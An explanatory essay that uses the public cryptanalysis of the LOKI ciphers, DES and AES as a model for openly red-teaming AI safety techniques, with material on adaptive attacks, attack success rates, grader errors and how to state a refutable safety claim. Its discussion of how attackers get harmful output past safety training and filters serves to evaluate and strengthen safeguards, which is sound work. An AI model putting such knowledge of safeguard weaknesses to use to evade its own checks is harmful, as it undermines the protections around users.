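# Public cryptanalysis of candidate ciphers as a model for open red-teaming of AI safety techniques

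## Ciphers, AI safety techniques and attack before adoption

Public cryptanalysis is the open study of ways to defeat ciphers. A designer publishes a proposed cipher in full, and anyone who wants to can attack it, often for years, before a standards body or a company decides whether to rely on it. AI developers face a comparable decision about safety techniques, which are methods for stopping an AI system from causing harm. They also need to know whether a technique holds up against people trying to defeat it, and some now invite outsiders to try. How useful the cryptographers' procedure is to them depends on what each field is testing and who does the testing.

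### Block ciphers and exhaustive search

A block cipher scrambles data in fixed-size blocks under a secret key, and anyone who holds the key can reverse the scrambling. *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1996) defines it as a function that takes a key and an n-bit block (the plaintext) and returns an n-bit block (the ciphertext), where no two plaintexts give the same ciphertext under the same key.

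A toy cipher with three-bit blocks has eight possible blocks, from 000 to 111, and each key stands for one way of rearranging them. There are 40,320 possible rearrangements, but a four-bit key has only 16 values, so the cipher uses at most 16 of them. The designer wants those 16 to look randomly chosen, so that an attacker who has seen how a few blocks are encrypted learns as little as possible about the rest. Real block ciphers work the same way, but with far too many possible blocks to list. *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies a cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

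A block cipher scrambles data thoroughly with simple operations by repeating one scrambling step, called a round, many times. AES uses 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key length, and attackers commonly begin with a version that has fewer.

One attack works on every block cipher. In exhaustive search, the attacker takes a plaintext block with its matching ciphertext and tries every possible key until one of them turns the first into the second. A 64-bit key has 2^64 possible values, about 18 billion billion, and on average the right one turns up halfway through. At a trillion keys a second, the rate in a teaching example from The Open University, the full search would take about 213 days. Each bit that the designer leaves off the key, or that the attacker works out by other means, halves the job: 107 days for 63 bits, and about 20 hours for 56. In the other direction the numbers soon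 become absurd. A 128-bit key would take some 10^19 years, against roughly 10^10 for the age of the universe. (With a 64-bit key and 64-bit blocks, a single pair of plaintext and ciphertext is not quite enough, since about one wrong key will fit it by chance. A second pair removes the doubt.)

Cleverer attacks usually need more data than this, and cryptographers classify them by what the attacker can see. The attacker may see only intercepted ciphertext, or may also know some of the matching plaintext. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks the plaintexts and receives their ciphertexts. Against the toy cipher, that could mean asking for the encryptions of 000 and 001 and studying how the one changed bit affects the output. Differential cryptanalysis extends this idea to recover keys by tracking how chosen differences between inputs pass through the rounds. Menezes and colleagues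 note that it is customary to require resistance to chosen-plaintext attack even where no real attacker could mount one, because a cipher that withstands it also withstands attackers who see less.

### What counts as a break

Cryptographers use "broken" more broadly than outsiders, who take it to mean that somebody can read a cipher's messages. Bruce Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2000), defines a break as any weakness that an attacker can exploit with less work than exhaustive search. If exhaustive search takes 2^128 encryptions, an attack that takes 2^110 is a break, even though it would run for about 40 trillion years at a trillion encryptions a second. The attack may also need impossible amounts of data or storage. Designers normally claim that no attack takes less work than exhaustive search, so a break is an attack on the full cipher that takes less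 work than they claimed, whether or not anyone could carry it out.

There are good reasons for being so strict. With few exceptions, practical ciphers come with no proof of security, and Menezes and colleagues call the work required by the best known attack the best available measure of security. If an attack takes less work than the designers claimed, they have misunderstood something about their cipher, and nobody knows how much further the required work will fall. According to Schneier, most breaks also start against versions with fewer rounds and reach the full cipher later, maybe years later. A cipher that is in millions of devices by then is expensive to replace.

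The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard before AES, had 16 rounds and a 56-bit key, so finding the key by trying each possibility takes 2^55 trials on average. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), describe their method as the first published attack to break all 16 rounds with less work than that.

When a cipher has not been broken, cryptographers track its security margin, the distance between the best known attack and the full cipher. Mouha (2021), in *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, lists an attack on AES with a 128-bit key that gets through seven of the ten rounds with a time complexity of 2^99, leaving a margin of three rounds. The review also shows that it is not always clear what counts as a break. Biclique attacks cover all ten rounds with a complexity of about 2^126, roughly a quarter of the full search.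 Mouha counts these as weaknesses because they do not work on every cipher of the same dimensions. But they still amount to an exhaustive search over part of the cipher, and on one common way of counting operations they leave its rated strength unchanged. NIST's 2023 update of the standard still specifies AES. Whether a security claim is false, even slightly, is a separate question from whether to keep using the cipher.

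### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for publishing

The rule behind this practice dates from 1883, when August Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By secrecy he meant that of the tables, codebooks and devices rather than the key. In an army, these pass through so many hands that any engagement might give them away, and correspondents can change a key more easily than a whole system in the middle of a campaign. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else counts as public knowledge.

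Strictly speaking, this principle is about what designers should assume, and Petitcolas points out that it does not oblige them to publish. Kerckhoffs went further, urging the French war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries might even copy.

The stronger argument for publication today is that designers can't reliably judge their own algorithms. Schneier writes in *Schneier's Law* that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself cannot break. It is much harder to create one that nobody else can break, and the only way to show that an algorithm is that strong is to have the best cryptographers analyse it for years. Designers get that analysis by publishing, which gives attackers little help if the security really does depend only on the key.

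A brief expert review is a poor substitute for public cryptanalysis. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client fixed it, and the company broke the new version in two days. Schneier worries more about weak designs that pass a first review, because usually nobody looks at them again.

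Secrecy can still have some value. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI can learn from the security field's long argument about openness. They object to relying on secrecy, but concede that a designer who has done everything else well may make an attacker's work harder by also hiding the design.

The principle needs care when applied to AI, because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has no key, no small secret that the developer could replace after a leak. Hall and colleagues add two differences. In a security system the design is usually separate from the private data it handles, whereas a model's behaviour cannot be understood apart from its training data, which may be private or legally awkward to release. Publishing the measures that an AI system optimises can also make them easier to game, so disclosure itself may make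 the system less useful, a problem for which they see no good parallel in security. Publishing a safety technique in full may therefore have drawbacks that publishing a sound cipher does not.

### Safety training, safeguards and red-teaming

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A safety training method changes those weights. For example, the developer may pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model further on the pairs until it also refuses similar requests that were not among them. A safeguard leaves the weights alone and adds something outside the model, such as a filter that checks every request and answer and blocks the ones it classes as harmful.

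Anyone planning a test needs to distinguish the model's safety training from the filter around it. An attacker who types into a finished product usually faces both at once, so when no harmful answer appears, the tester cannot tell whether the model refused or the filter blocked the answer. Only testing the model without its filter can settle that. The distinction matters even more when a developer releases the weights for download, because the released model keeps its training but has a filter only if whoever runs it adds one.

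Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the word to Cold War military simulations in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team the home side. Cybersecurity borrowed it for staged break-ins, and AI then borrowed it from cybersecurity, though the word has since lost some of the fairly definite meaning it had there. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in a contest that the White House co-hosted. They mostly typed requests that might coax a model into behaving badly. Some experts think this is closer to stress testing than to red-teaming in the older sense. It also leaves out threats such as theft of the model or tampering with its training data. CSET regards red-teaming as a single phase of testing and warns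 that a model can go through it without being safe or secure. Readers can learn very little from the fact that a red team examined a model unless the developer also reports what the team could see, what it could do and how long it had.

In AI, an adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Cryptographers use "adaptive" differently. In an adaptive chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker chooses each new plaintext based on earlier results. Cryptographers hardly need a term for the AI sense, because they follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that every attacker knows the whole design. AI researchers have to make this assumption explicit, because a filter may stop every attack on a list that predates it and still fail against the first person who reads how it works.

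Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader (a person or another program) counts as successful. If the grader marks the answers to 30 of 1,000 attempts as harmful, the rate is 3 per cent. The rate depends on who attacked and how strictly the grader judged, whereas a correct attack on a cipher is valid no matter who found it.

### The procedure and the people who carry it out

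Stripped of its history, the cryptographers' procedure has five steps, and each has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Step | Cipher | AI safety technique |
|---|---|---|
| State a claim | No attack on the full cipher costs less than exhaustive search | The technique prevents a named kind of harm, against an attacker with stated knowledge and means |
| Give access | The complete specification, from which anyone can build a working copy | Anything from a chat window to the weights and the training method |
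| Attack | Cryptanalysis, often on fewer rounds first | Red-teaming, including adaptive attacks |
| Read the result | Cost of the best attack; security margin | Attack success rate, and the kinds of failure behind it |
| Decide | Repair, withdraw or adopt | Repair, withdraw or adopt |

The AES competition followed this pattern. In its call for submissions, NIST said it would judge candidates partly by how indistinguishable their output was from a random rearrangement of the possible blocks, which gave attackers a definite claim to refute. It chose Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000 and made it the standard a year later. It is also normal for designers to repair a cipher after an attack. LOKI's designers, for example, published a new version in 1991 after attacks on the first.

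The claim takes longer to state for an AI technique, because "harm" has no definition as precise as "using fewer resources than exhaustive search". A threat model has to supply the missing precision by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the attacker has. Hall and colleagues observe that security engineers also use threat models to state what a system does not protect against, and they find that AI research does this less thoroughly.

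In their own case study, companies adopted anonymization, the removal of identifying details from a dataset, before outsiders had tried to break it. The companies thought anonymizing data was enough to justify publishing it. AOL and Netflix both released user records on that basis, and outsiders then identified some of the users. The attacks changed practice, and organisations now seem less willing to publish such data, but nobody could take back the records already released.

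In the AES competition, the designers, the attackers and the adopter were different people. Daemen and Rijmen designed the cipher, NIST adopted it, and any cryptographer could attack it without permission because the specification was public. Some AI safety techniques also come from outside the company that uses them, such as training methods published by academics, and the attackers include developers' own staff, hired specialists, independent researchers and the general public. Very often, though, a model's developer both designs the safety technique and decides whether it is good enough to use. Rejecting the technique would delay the developer's own product, whereas NIST could reject a weak candidate and pick another. The developer also commonly controls the attackers' access. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work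 needed to find flaws, and that some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

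## LOKI89 to LOKI91: one cycle from publication to redesign

LOKI is a family of three block ciphers by Australian cryptographers. Lawrie Brown, Josef Pieprzyk and Jennifer Seberry published the first in 1990 as a possible replacement for DES. Other cryptographers found faults in it, and the designers found more. In November 1991 the designers and Matthew Kwan presented a repaired version, LOKI91, and renamed the original LOKI89. The cycle took less than two years. Most of the attacks reduce to arithmetic that a reader can check.

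The designers also submitted LOKI to RIPE, a European project that was assembling a portfolio of methods for protecting data integrity. According to Schneier (1996) in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, six research groups ran the project, received 32 submissions after calls in 1989 and 1991, and spent 350 person-months evaluating them. RIPE did not select LOKI, but this is weak evidence about LOKI's strength as a cipher, because the project wanted methods that detect tampering rather than ones that keep messages secret. The submission did give a group of experts a reason to study the design, and they found one of its faults.

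### How LOKI works

LOKI encrypts 64-bit blocks under a 64-bit key in 16 rounds. Like DES, it is a Feistel cipher, which means that each round changes only half of the block. The cipher splits the block into two 32-bit halves, left and right. In each round, it feeds the right half and a 32-bit round key into a scrambling function, F, XORs the output with the left half, and swaps the halves. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing the same string in twice cancels it out, so anyone with the key can undo a round, even if F cannot be run backwards.

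F starts by XORing the right half with the round key. It expands the resulting 32 bits to 48 by using 16 of them twice, then splits the 48 into four groups of 12. Each group goes into an S-box, a fixed table that replaces 12 bits with 8. LOKI's four S-boxes are identical. Finally, F rearranges the 32 output bits.

A key schedule derives the 16 round keys from the 64-bit key. LOKI89's schedule was very simple. It split the key into two halves, and in each round it used the left half as the round key, rotated that half by 12 bits (bits pushed off one end reappear at the other) and swapped the halves. LOKI89 also XORed the whole key into the block before the first round and after the last.

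### Fifteen equivalent keys

Every LOKI89 key has 15 others that encrypt every block identically, so the cipher has only 2^60 keys that behave differently, not the 2^64 its designers had claimed. Eli Biham, members of the RIPE consortium and the designers themselves all found this independently. Lars Knudsen, a cryptographer at Aarhus University, which was one of the RIPE groups, presented his own analysis at the conference where the designers presented LOKI91. *Cryptanalysis of LOKI* (Knudsen, 1991) showed that the same loss affects any version of LOKI that a user builds with different S-boxes.

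LOKI89 has equivalent keys because of how its key schedule interacts with the two extra XORs, which combine the key with the block at the start and end of encryption. A 32-bit string that repeats the same four bits eight times, such as 0101 0101 and so on, is unchanged by a 12-bit rotation, which moves it by exactly three groups. If this string is XORed into both halves of the key, every round key changes by the string, and so do both halves of the block after the initial XOR. When F XORs the right half with the round key, the two changes cancel, so F returns the same output as before. The string stays in the block until the final XOR with the key removes it, leaving the original ciphertext. Of the 16 possible four-bit patterns, all zeros changes nothing, and the other 15 give the equivalent keys.

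An attacker can shorten the search further by putting different patterns into the two halves of the key. The changes inside F still cancel if the attacker also makes a matching change to the plaintext, and the ciphertext then changes predictably. Cryptographers call this a complementation property. With a few chosen plaintexts, an attacker can use it to rule out 256 keys with each trial, and Schneier says the total reduction in exhaustive search is a factor of 256. At a trillion keys a second, using the equivalent keys cuts the 213-day search to about 13 days, and using the full complementation property cuts it to 20 hours.

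The equivalent keys were a more serious problem in hashing. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two messages with the same fingerprint. The designers had proposed ways to build a hash function from LOKI, including a Single Block Hash mode that feeds the message into the key input. In that mode, two equivalent keys correspond to two messages with the same fingerprint. Knudsen noted that such collisions were very easy to find.

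By the strict definition, this was already a break of the full cipher, though a mild one for encryption. A search through 2^60 keys was still infeasible in 1991, and the designers could remove the fault without changing the scrambling function.

### Differential attacks on fewer rounds

Differential cryptanalysis threatened LOKI's scrambling function. Biham and Shamir introduced the method in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, a report dated July 1990. They could break DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds in fewer than 2^56 operations. Brown and his colleagues had designed LOKI in September 1989. Citizendium's *LOKI (cipher)* notes that the method had not yet appeared in the open literature, so the designers could not have tested LOKI against it. They had also started from the structure of DES, and Biham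 and Shamir later concluded that almost any structural change to DES makes it much weaker.

In a differential attack, the attacker encrypts pairs of plaintexts, choosing every pair to have the same XOR, called the difference. Each round XORs its key into both members of a pair, which leaves their difference unchanged, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

Only the S-boxes make the outcome uncertain. For any input difference, some output differences occur more often than others, and the attacker can count how often each occurs by trying all 4,096 possible inputs. If the right halves of the two blocks are equal, F gives the same output for both, so the attacker can predict the difference after that round with certainty.

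A characteristic is a list of the differences the attacker expects after each round. To estimate how often a pair of plaintexts will follow it, the attacker multiplies the probabilities of the separate rounds. A pair that follows it narrows down the last round key, because only some values of that key fit the two ciphertexts. The attacker collects many pairs and counts how often each value fits, until the right one stands out. If one pair in N follows the characteristic on average, the attack needs at least N pairs, and usually a few times more.

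Biham and Shamir could use this method to break LOKI89 with up to 11 of its 16 rounds faster than by exhaustive search. (LOKI's designers give both 10 and 11 in their account of the attack. Schneier, citing Biham and Shamir's own paper, gives 11.) The designers then did better, describing an attack on 14 rounds in *Improving Resistance to Differential Cryptanalysis and the Redesign of LOKI* (Brown, Kwan, Pieprzyk and Seberry, 1991).

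The characteristic repeats every three rounds, and one of the three holds with certainty. In each of the other two, a given input difference to one S-box must produce a particular output difference, which happens for 28 of the 4,096 possible inputs, a probability of about 2^-7.2. Twelve rounds include eight of these uncertain rounds, so a pair follows the whole characteristic with a probability of about (2^-7.2)^8, or 2^-57.6. The attacker needs several such pairs, so the attack takes about 2^59 pairs in total.

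Even against 14 rounds, the attack offered a doubtful gain over exhaustive key search. Each pair takes two encryptions, so 2^59 pairs take 2^60 encryptions unless the attacker can reuse plaintexts. That is a sixteenth of the work the designers had claimed an attacker would need, but no less than searching LOKI89's 2^60 effective keys. Knudsen, who also reached 14 rounds, called the cipher vulnerable "at least in principle".

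None of these differential attacks reached all 16 rounds. A ninth uncertain step would lower the probability to about 2^-64.8, too low for an attack, because 64-bit blocks allow only 2^63 pairs with any given difference. Knudsen could not find a characteristic probable enough to break the full cipher either. The attacks did reduce LOKI89's security margin, first to five rounds and then to two.

Two rounds is a thin margin against a method little more than a year old. Biham and Shamir later went from breaking 15 rounds of DES to breaking all 16, and LOKI's designers had good reason to redesign their cipher before the same happened to it.

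LOKI's designers also suggested that users could build private versions with different S-boxes, and described how to do so. Knudsen warned that such a version might be broken by a differential attack even with all 16 rounds. Public analysis of the standard S-boxes would not have protected its users, because differential attacks depend on the exact contents of the S-boxes.

### Four guidelines and four changes

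The designers drew four guidelines from all this:

- The key schedule should produce as few equivalent or related keys as possible.
- Two different inputs to F should rarely give the same output.
- The cipher should have enough rounds to make exhaustive search the cheapest attack.
- Nobody should be able to make all the S-boxes output zero at once.

The last guideline is for hashing, where an attacker may control the key input and so choose what goes into F. If F outputs zero, the round only swaps the two halves of the block.

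Schneier lists four changes in LOKI91, and each answers a fault in the original.

| Change in LOKI91 | Fault in LOKI89 |
|---|---|
| The key schedule swaps the key halves every second round instead of every round | The regular schedule gave equivalent and related keys |
| It rotates by 13 and 12 bits in turn instead of always by 12 | A repeated four-bit pattern survives a 12-bit rotation |
| The cipher no longer XORs the key into the block at the start and end | These two steps made the changes behind the equivalent keys cancel |
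| A new formula generates the S-boxes | Some differences passed through too easily, and some inputs made F output zero |

Published descriptions of LOKI91 differed in places. Brown and Kwan distributed source code for both versions with a note that lists only two changes, to the rotation and the S-box formula, and describes the algorithms as otherwise identical. Schneier lists the removal of the final XOR with the key as a change, but includes that XOR in his description of LOKI91 a few lines later. An attacker working from the wrong description could spend months on a cipher that nobody had proposed. Brown and Kwan guarded against this by supplying test data and a certification program so that anyone could check that they had built the right version.

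The new S-boxes made the designers' own attack much harder. In LOKI91, the best step of the kind used in their characteristic works for 16 of 4,096 inputs instead of 28, so its probability falls from 2^-7.2 to 2^-8. The probability of eight such steps falls from 2^-57.6 to 2^-64, which makes a successful pair more than 80 times rarer. The designers could therefore keep 16 rounds and avoid slowing the cipher down. They estimated that a differential attack on LOKI91 would need 2^80 or 2^92 pairs, depending on the kind of characteristic, but only 2^63 exist.

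LOKI's designers could repair the cipher with so few changes because they could trace each fault to a particular component and replace it. The developer of a safety training method can seldom do this, since training adjusts a model's weights together and no single part of the model contains the refusals.

### What attackers found in LOKI91

Within about a year, Knudsen (1992) examined the new version in *Cryptanalysis of LOKI91*, first checking its resistance to differential attack. Biham and Shamir had meanwhile improved their method, and a 13-round characteristic might now be enough to attack all 16 rounds. Knudsen proved that LOKI91 has no 13-round characteristic with a probability above 2^-63.

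He did this by counting free rounds. In a round that is not free, the likeliest step has a probability of about 2^-6.3. Eleven such rounds would already take the total below 2^-63, so at least three of the 13 have to be free. Two free rounds in succession would mean that the two blocks were identical throughout, so no more than seven can be free. Knudsen then worked out the highest possible probability for each remaining case:

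| Free rounds out of 13 | Probability at most |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2^-78 |
| 6 | 2^-64.2 |
| 5 | 2^-63.9 |
| 4 | 2^-63.2 |

With only three free rounds, nearly every other round would have to use the most likely step, and those steps do not fit together. The case with seven free rounds roughly agrees with the lower of the designers' two estimates. The other limits are far closer to the threshold for an attack. They are upper limits, so the best real characteristic may be less probable, but they are much less reassuring than 2^80 and 2^92.

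Knudsen added that he had not proved LOKI91 resistant. A characteristic specifies the difference after every round, but an attacker may need only the right differences at the beginning and the end. Many characteristics can connect the two, and their probabilities add up. Computing that sum for LOKI91 seemed extremely difficult, and he did not attempt it. Multiplying the probabilities of single rounds also assumes that the round keys are independent. They are not, but tests on LOKI89 suggested that the assumption introduces little error over a few rounds.

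Knudsen had more success with the key schedule, the part the designers had reworked most. For every key K there is another key, K*, whose first 14 round keys are the last 14 of K. Encryption under K therefore consists of two rounds followed by the 14 shared ones, while encryption under K* starts with the shared rounds and ends with two others. The attacker first runs a plaintext through two rounds with each of the 2^32 possible left halves of K, and obtains the encryption of each result under the secret key. After trying K on the original plaintext, the attacker can then test K* with only one or two more rounds.

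LOKI91 also kept part of the complementation property. As in DES, flipping every bit of the key and the plaintext flips every bit of the ciphertext. The new rotations removed the other patterns, but this one survived because rotating a string of 32 ones leaves it unchanged.

By combining the two weaknesses, an attacker can test four keys with little more computation than it takes to test one. The attack requires 2^33 + 2 chosen plaintexts, about 69 gigabytes of storage for ciphertext, and 1.07 × 2^62 encryptions. It would shorten the 213-day search to 57 days. Knudsen called this "a weak attack", because nobody was likely to obtain so many chosen plaintexts and a search through 2^62 keys was infeasible anyway. He compared it with Biham and Shamir's attack on full DES, which takes far less computation (about 2^37 steps) but needs 2^47 chosen plaintexts, some 16,000 times as many. LOKI91 was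 therefore also broken in the strict sense, though by a smaller factor than LOKI89.

Knudsen also reported an exhaustive count showing that F in LOKI91 can produce only about 8 in 13 of the 2^32 possible outputs, whereas F in DES can produce all of them. Neighbouring S-boxes share some input bits, so certain combinations of outputs never occur. He could not turn this into an attack and left open whether it was a weakness, but publishing it allowed other cryptanalysts to build on it.

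Biham found a stronger attack on the key schedule in his work on related keys, where the attacker sees encryptions under two or more unknown keys and knows how those keys are related. According to Schneier, Biham could break LOKI91 with 2^32 chosen plaintexts. LOKI89 had needed only 2^17, so the redesign multiplied the data required by about 32,000. But the attack works however many rounds the cipher has, so extra rounds give no protection against it. People who only encrypt messages would rarely give an attacker related keys. The attack is a greater worry in hashing, where the attacker may control the key input. Schneier thought designers could easily prevent it by avoiding such a simple key schedule.

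Linear cryptanalysis was published after both versions of LOKI. It looks for equations between bits of the plaintext, the ciphertext and the key that hold slightly more or less often than half the time. A computer search for the best such equations found that both LOKI89 and LOKI91 resist the attack, and it also confirmed that Knudsen's differential characteristics were the best available. By then cryptographers were attacking LOKI91 to try out new methods as well as to test the cipher itself. Knudsen and Robshaw, for example, demonstrated a non-linear extension of linear cryptanalysis on it. Their attacks could potentially recover seven more bits of the key than existing linear methods, with less than a quarter of the plaintext.

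### Whether the designers meant the ciphers for use

Wikipedia's editors describe LOKI89 and LOKI91 as "academic efforts" to advance block cipher design rather than algorithms for use. This judgement already appeared in a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *LOKI*, which cites the papers by Knudsen and Biham for the attacks but cites no source for the judgement.

LOKI's designers proposed it as an alternative to DES, submitted it to RIPE and supplied working code. In their conference slides, *LOKI97*, Brown, Pieprzyk and Seberry (1998) still called full LOKI89 secure, and full LOKI91 secure against both differential and linear cryptanalysis. But they acknowledged weaknesses in LOKI91's key schedule and put its effective key size at about 60 bits, compared with the 62 left by Knudsen's 1992 attack.

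"Academic efforts" reasonably describes what became of LOKI89 and LOKI91, given how much analysis they attracted. The phrase is not evidence that their designers released them only for study, and LOKI is a poor precedent for publishing a safety technique for that purpose alone.

### LOKI97 and the AES competition

The same three designers entered a third version, LOKI97, in the competition that produced AES. It had 128-bit blocks and keys of up to 256 bits, and its round function sent the data through two layers of S-boxes instead of one. Brown and colleagues took their aims from Knudsen's work: no simple relations between data and keys, no keys weaker than others, and resistance to differential and linear attacks. After two versions with faulty key schedules, they built the new schedule from the cipher's non-linear round function.

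Roback and Dworkin (1999) report that 200 cryptographers met in Ventura, California, in August 1998 for the first conference on the candidates. The designers' slides for that conference already included a differential and a linear attack on LOKI97, which Knudsen and Vincent Rijmen had suggested, and changes that might stop both. Knudsen and Rijmen set out the weaknesses in January 1999. According to the lecture slide *Security of Loki97*, a one-bit difference in the round function's input was too likely to produce a one-bit difference in its output, and the round key alone determined part of the input to the second layer of S-boxes, which could bias the output. The second fault came from the extra layer, which the designers had added to strengthen the cipher.

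In *Status Report on the First Round of the Development*, NIST's account of how it chose the finalists, Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999) report that the attacks, which NIST verified, need about 2^56 chosen or known plaintexts. With 16-byte blocks, that is more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of plaintext, so the attacks were impractical. But for a cipher with keys of at least 128 bits, this was a far worse result than any attack on either earlier version had achieved in ordinary encryption.

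NIST left LOKI97 out of the five finalists. Nechvatal and colleagues listed "no significant advantages" for it and found it slow and poorly suited to smart cards. They concluded from the LOKI family's history that lineage alone does not guarantee security. Rijmen and Knudsen, who attacked LOKI97, had also helped design competing candidates. Rijmen worked on Rijndael and Knudsen on Serpent, and both ciphers became finalists.

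The designers had a second chance in 1991, but not with LOKI97. Submitters could propose modifications before the next round, but NIST based its assessments largely on the original versions because the public had not yet examined the modified ones. LOKI97's designers had a possible repair by August 1998, but it would have needed its own attack phase, and NIST had other candidates in which nobody had found a serious fault.

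## Writing a claim that can be refuted, and giving attackers access

LOKI89's designers claimed that an attacker would face 2^64 keys. The actual number was 2^60, and cryptographers could say exactly how far the cipher fell short because the designers had given a figure. An AI developer who wants outsiders to test a safety technique needs a similar claim that a possible result would contradict. The attackers then need enough access to produce that result if the claim is false.

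### A number fixed in advance

NIST's search for new digital signature schemes shows how much cryptographers settle before the attacks begin. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. NIST wants schemes that quantum computers cannot defeat. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* defines a successful attack. The attacker may obtain signatures on up to 2^64 messages, choosing each one in the light of earlier results, and succeeds by forging a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. (NIST reserves the right to consider attacks that need more signatures.)

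The criteria also set the minimum amount of computation such an attack must take, in five categories. In the lowest, an attack must take at least about as much computation as finding the key of a block cipher with a 128-bit key, such as AES. NIST estimates that this search takes 2^143 gates, or about 33,000 for each of the 2^128 keys, where a gate is one elementary operation on bits. In the highest category, the key has 256 bits and the estimate is 2^272 gates.

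NIST tied the categories to existing ciphers and hash functions because nobody can predict how fast or cheap quantum computers will become. NIST estimates that a quantum attack on AES with a 128-bit key would take 2^170 gates divided by the number of gates the machine can run in sequence. A machine limited to 2^40 sequential gates, about a year's work for the designs NIST had in mind, would need 2^130 gates in total. That estimate may change with the forecasts, but submissions would still have to be as hard to break as the same cipher.

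3WISE, a scheme submitted in 2023, fell short of the required security level. Smith-Tone (2023) pointed out in *OFFICIAL COMMENT* that a brute-force search against its lowest category would take about 2^131 gates, too few by a factor of 4,096. The submitter seemed to have misread the call, and slightly larger parameters would have fixed this. Nobody could carry out a search of 2^131 gates, so it counted as a flaw only because the call set a required number. Smith-Tone also described a far worse attack, which broke every version in under 30 seconds.

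### What a claim about a safety technique has to fix

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* also begins with the claim. Developers should turn each usage rule into a requirement, and state which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. For example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent that use. This is a good start, but an attacker still cannot tell how much help from the model would count as a failure, or how many attempts are allowed.

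*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute, suggests that developers could use a numerical estimate of the effort a malicious user would need to get past their safeguards. This is the closest equivalent AI testers have to the gate counts used to measure the computation needed to attack a cipher. A developer would estimate the effort by red-teaming, feed it into a model of how far such obstacles deter real misuse, and compare the resulting risk with a limit set beforehand.

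Most testers instead report an attack success rate, whose meaning depends on choices they often leave unstated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list four: what counts as success, which requests the attacker tries to get answered, the conditions under which the attacker works, and how the tester combines repeated tries. They cite a study that reported 89 per cent for its own attack, which had 392 tries at each request, and 31 per cent for an older attack, which had one. A request that succeeds on 1 per cent of tries has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392.

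Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study to a Llama 2 model without any disguise. When they drew 50 answers to each request, 83 per cent of the requests produced at least one answer that counted as harmful. The original study had reported 31 per cent from single answers, with a different grader. Some of the requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of ten about political activity clearly broke the company policy that the set was meant to test.

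The grader's mistakes can also make equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader judges 80 per cent of each model's answers correctly. On the first model it catches 90 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the harmless ones, so the measured failure rate is 60 per cent. On the second it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent, so the measured rate is 46 per cent, 14 points lower. False alarms are an even bigger problem when failures are rare. If a grader flags 2 per cent of harmless answers, a perfect model will appear to fail 2 per cent of the time, and nobody can use that grader alone to test a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent.

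A claim also has to name one version of the model. NIST allowed no amendments to the signature schemes after the submission deadline, so every attacker worked on the same version of each scheme. AI companies, by contrast, often update a model without telling its users. Finally, the developer has to limit how much usefulness the model loses, because a model can avoid causing harm by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

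CSET (2025) suggests that red teams always test an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one. Without this comparison, a developer may credit the safety technique with preventing harm that the model could not have caused anyway.

### An illustrative claim

A claim about a safety training method might look like this. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Term | Illustrative value |
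|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.1, with fixed weights and no filter around it |
| Forbidden outcome | Instructions, not supplied by the attacker, that a competent person could follow for any of 40 listed tasks |
| Grader | Three named experts with a published marking guide, of whom two must agree |
| Attackers' knowledge | The full training method, the task list and all published attacks, but not the weights |
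| Attackers' means | For each team, 200 working hours and 100,000 queries within 60 days |
| Limit on failures | No team obtains such instructions for more than two of the 40 tasks |
| Limit on lost usefulness | On 1,000 harmless questions about the same subjects, at most 20 fewer correct answers than the same model without the safety training |

A team that obtains instructions for three tasks after 150 hours and 60,000 queries refutes the claim. The claim also fails if, in a test of usefulness, the model answers 930 questions correctly and the version without safety training answers 960. A team that succeeds on only two tasks does not refute it, though the developer still has two failures to study. The claim also stands if an automatic grader reports five successes but the experts confirm only two.

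One team might need 400 hours to succeed on three tasks, and another might get hold of the weights and retrain the model. Neither result would refute the claim, because both fall outside it. They would still be useful, like the attack on 14 of LOKI89's 16 rounds, because they would show how close attackers have come. If every team stays within the limits and none succeeds on more than two tasks, how far the claim holds for other attackers is partly a statistical question.

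The hours in this claim mostly measure the work of devising an attack, whereas NIST's gates measure the computation needed to run one, however many years cryptanalysts spent devising it. Once somebody publishes a successful attack on the model, the next person may need only minutes to repeat it. The developer therefore has to test the claim again as new attacks appear, and the AI Security Institute includes a plan for regular reassessment as one of its five steps.
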